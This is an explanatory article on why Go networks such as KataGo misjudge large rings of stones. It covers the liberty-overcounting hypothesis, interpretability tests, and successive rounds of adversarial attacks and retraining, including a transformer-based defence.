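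In a group that branches without forming a loop, each total starts at the tip of a branch and counts every liberty once. A loop has no tip, so the totals keep going around it and count the same liberties again.

In an invented example, a black ring of 20 stones follows the outline of a six-by-six square and has three liberties, each next to a different stone. A total that travels clockwise at one stone per layer has gone all the way round after 20 layers and is 3, which is correct. It then counts the same liberties again, reaching 6 after 40 layers and 9 after 60. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had 79 layers, enough for almost four laps.

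Suppose that Black can save the ring only by capturing a white group with five liberties, and that the two groups share no liberties. Black loses this race with the ring's three liberties, even when moving first. The inflated total of nine would be enough to win even when White moves first, so a network that relied on it would rate a defensive move as unnecessary.

Ordinary code avoids the mistake by keeping a list of the stones it has already visited. A network would have to record where each total came from, which takes up more of its capacity and is probably harder to learn. The record would also rarely help. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason, and even then the ring often has enough real liberties or eyes to live, so the network evaluates it correctly despite the wrong count. He was more than 70% confident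 that local counting and scarce data are the main reason for the fault, though he allowed that some details might be wrong.

### Liberty inputs and eyes

KataGo's input planes would mark the ring in the example as having exactly three liberties, but KataGo can still make the error. The planes stop at three, and KataGo often makes its fatal mistake several moves before the capture, when the ring may have more. The planes also give only literal liberties, so the network has to estimate fighting liberties itself. Because rings are so rare in training, training does little to lower the network's confidence in its estimates for them.

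In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), which examines Leela Zero's network, Wu explains why he thinks eyes, which no input plane counts, would make a cleaner test of his hypothesis. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it again on a second lap around the ring, the network will count two eyes. In nearly all the training data, a group with two or more eyes lives whatever surrounds it, so the network should confidently predict that the ring is safe.

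An inflated liberty count has a less predictable effect. A group with many liberties and no eyes still dies if every enemy group around it has two eyes, so the network may overcount the group's liberties and still predict that it will die. Wu's experiments, which examined the networks from the outside, suggested that they misjudge eyes in the same way as liberties.

### Cutting the ring

If the ring causes the error, cutting it should remove the error even when the rest of the fight stays the same. Wu edited many positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, but the enemy stones inside still couldn't get out. The misjudgment consistently went away, whether the ring had most of its liberties on the outside or shared them with the group inside.

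A LessWrong commenter doubted that overcounting fully explains the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems where a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo fails with interior liberties only when there is a large ring.

Wang and colleagues looked for a representation of the ring in KataGo's network by comparing the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes, on pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. In each pair, the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the state of the fight were the same. The activations at layer 25 were fairly similar for both positions, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board.

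The same channels stood out in a comparison of the June 2022 network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving a stone left it broken.

A few channels respond to the ring, but they might not be doing the counting. The two networks already differed clearly by about layer 16, and Wang and colleagues accept that the problem may start before layer 26. The sign of the activations also depended on whose turn it was. That would make sense if these channels carried an estimate of who is winning, which an earlier miscount had distorted.

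Wang and colleagues also didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment changed. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports this kind of causal test for ladders. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, and found a small set of components that cause Leela Zero's judgment of ladders.

A similar experiment on rings could test overcounting more directly. If Wu is right, adding one liberty to a ring should raise the network's internal total by more than one. The effect should be larger on a short ring than on a long one, because the totals can go around a short ring more times.

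### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Before there were any results, a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* asked whether this fault would resemble those of image classifiers, which can train on one set of misleading images and remain just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. The more hopeful possibility was that KataGo could learn to correct each weakness in turn, because the network would only need to evaluate rings roughly and search would correct the remaining errors.

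In mid-December 2022, Wu set about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from ring positions. He spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties or eyes. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

KataGo learned the simplest cases first. According to *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, in one position the policy's probability for the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. Wu saw the first hint of progress on rings with larger eyes only after about 21 networks. To capture such a ring, the attacker has to play stones inside the eye, let the opponent capture them, and play there again. The first of these moves looks good only if the network already judges the later positions correctly, so KataGo had to learn the sequence backwards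 from the end. In the example Wu discussed, the search seemed to need about 5,000 visits to find the move with one network and about 500 with the next.

By May 2023 the original adversary, which had won about 97% of its games, rarely won. It won 118 of 2,000 games against the new network without search and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the retrained networks. After the equivalent of another 1,155 days on one V100 processor, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, though in the published example the ring was in the middle of one side instead of the corner.

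The fine-tuned adversary had also become worse at beating the June 2022 network, winning 56% of its games. It had specialised in the rings that the new network still misjudged.

Tom Tseng and colleagues continued the contest in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which appeared in 2024 and then at the AAAI conference in 2025. They trained one adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because retraining had left fewer shapes that worked. (Another adversary beat this network without rings, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.)

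Wu added positions from both attacks to training in February 2024. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. But a third ring adversary won 75% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It needed only 293 more days of V100 time on top of the 2023 one.

The rings in this attack are larger and more oblong. In a game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo itself closed the ring on move 198, and that move made the ring impossible to save. The adversary captured it on move 233. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network, playing at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt. With the previous attack, he had needed more than 20 attempts against 512 visits, and he won only by threatening a large capture at the ring's tail when KataGo had its last chances to save the ring.

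### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept ring positions to a small share of training because he also wanted KataGo to improve at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues devoted a larger share of training to the weakness. Starting from the June 2022 network, they played 18% of training games against the current adversary and the rest as self-play. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo and repeated the cycle, for nine rounds in all.

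In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. The final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at ordinary Go with 4,096 visits, but remained far above human level. The last adversary, which trained against this final version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The table gives the win rate of the adversary that did best against each network. These adversaries had different amounts of training, so a lower win rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger defence.

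| Network attacked | Earlier training on rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of ring positions | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of ring positions | 65% | 35% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of ring positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Games against nine adversaries | 59% | 42% |

Each version of KataGo kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in the training data, but failed against new variations, such as a smaller group inside the ring, which make little difference to a human defender. This differs from the cycle a LessWrong commenter had thought possible, in which KataGo would learn to handle rings in one corner while forgetting how to handle them in another.

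The nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that hadn't played any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. KataGo's ring had loose connections and many adversary stones in atari around it. When the adversary threatened to cut one connection, KataGo defended it and lost the whole ring, which it could have saved by capturing one of the stones in atari.

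Training the adversaries also took much more compute than training the defences, about 5,114 days of V100 time over the nine rounds compared with about 282. More rounds might therefore work, but most of the compute would go into finding new attacks to train on.

### A network without convolutions

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches (here two by two points) and can relate distant patches directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer version from scratch by self-play, using the same inputs as KataGo, including the liberty planes. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

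Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. It also beat a small convolutional network trained for comparison, so its attack didn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

Breaking the ring helps here too. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average with 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right.

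Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution doesn't cause the fault, though they allowed that a much deeper transformer might not have it. Their result shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that misjudge rings. It doesn't rule out local overcounting, because a transformer can also learn to pass totals between neighbouring patches, though its design doesn't force it to. If the six-by-six ring in the invented example lined up with the patches, it would pass through eight of them. Sixteen layers would then be enough for a total to travel around the ring twice, so the network could count one eye as two.

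The transformer also lost to the adversary on a 13 by 13 board. If its problem were relating distant stones, it should do better on small boards. The loss is consistent with overcounting, which predicts no such improvement because the count can go around a shorter ring more times. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, so the result doesn't contradict him.

### Architecture, self-play or scarce data

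Architecture seems to make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on the same million games between strong human players. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks mixed in. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions with a ring already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

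This is weaker evidence of a repair than it looks, because nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo had also beaten the original adversary easily after a few months of training on ring positions. Still, the two networks learned from the same games, so data alone can't easily explain the large gap between them.

Self-play can't be necessary for a network to misjudge rings, because the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained had never played itself and still misjudged them badly. Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. They suggest that a program that only plays an equal copy of itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. Large rings almost never appear in either human games or self-play games.

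Wu's explanation of why the repairs failed also starts with scarce data. Rings vary in size, in the number and size of their eyes, in whether the group inside can live, and in whether another group outside joins the race. These differences combine into an enormous number of cases. Self-play explores ordinary capturing races reasonably well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An adversary therefore needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo still misjudges, and has little reason to look for others.

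This explains the pattern of repairs better than a shortage of examples would. In the nine rounds, almost a fifth of the games were against an adversary that builds rings, so rings were no longer rare, but each adversary kept building much the same kind. The results also suggest that KataGo probably learned exceptions for the rings it had trained on instead of replacing its faulty count with a correct one, since a correct count should work on any ring.

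The newest KataGo network known to have faced an adversary trained against it is still the one from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because their modified version of the program couldn't run it without extra engineering. By August 2026, the game-review program KaTrain included KataGo 1.18.1, and KataGo's newest networks are now transformers. If these networks are still trained on ring positions, they combine that training with a transformer architecture, two repairs that researchers have so far tested only separately.
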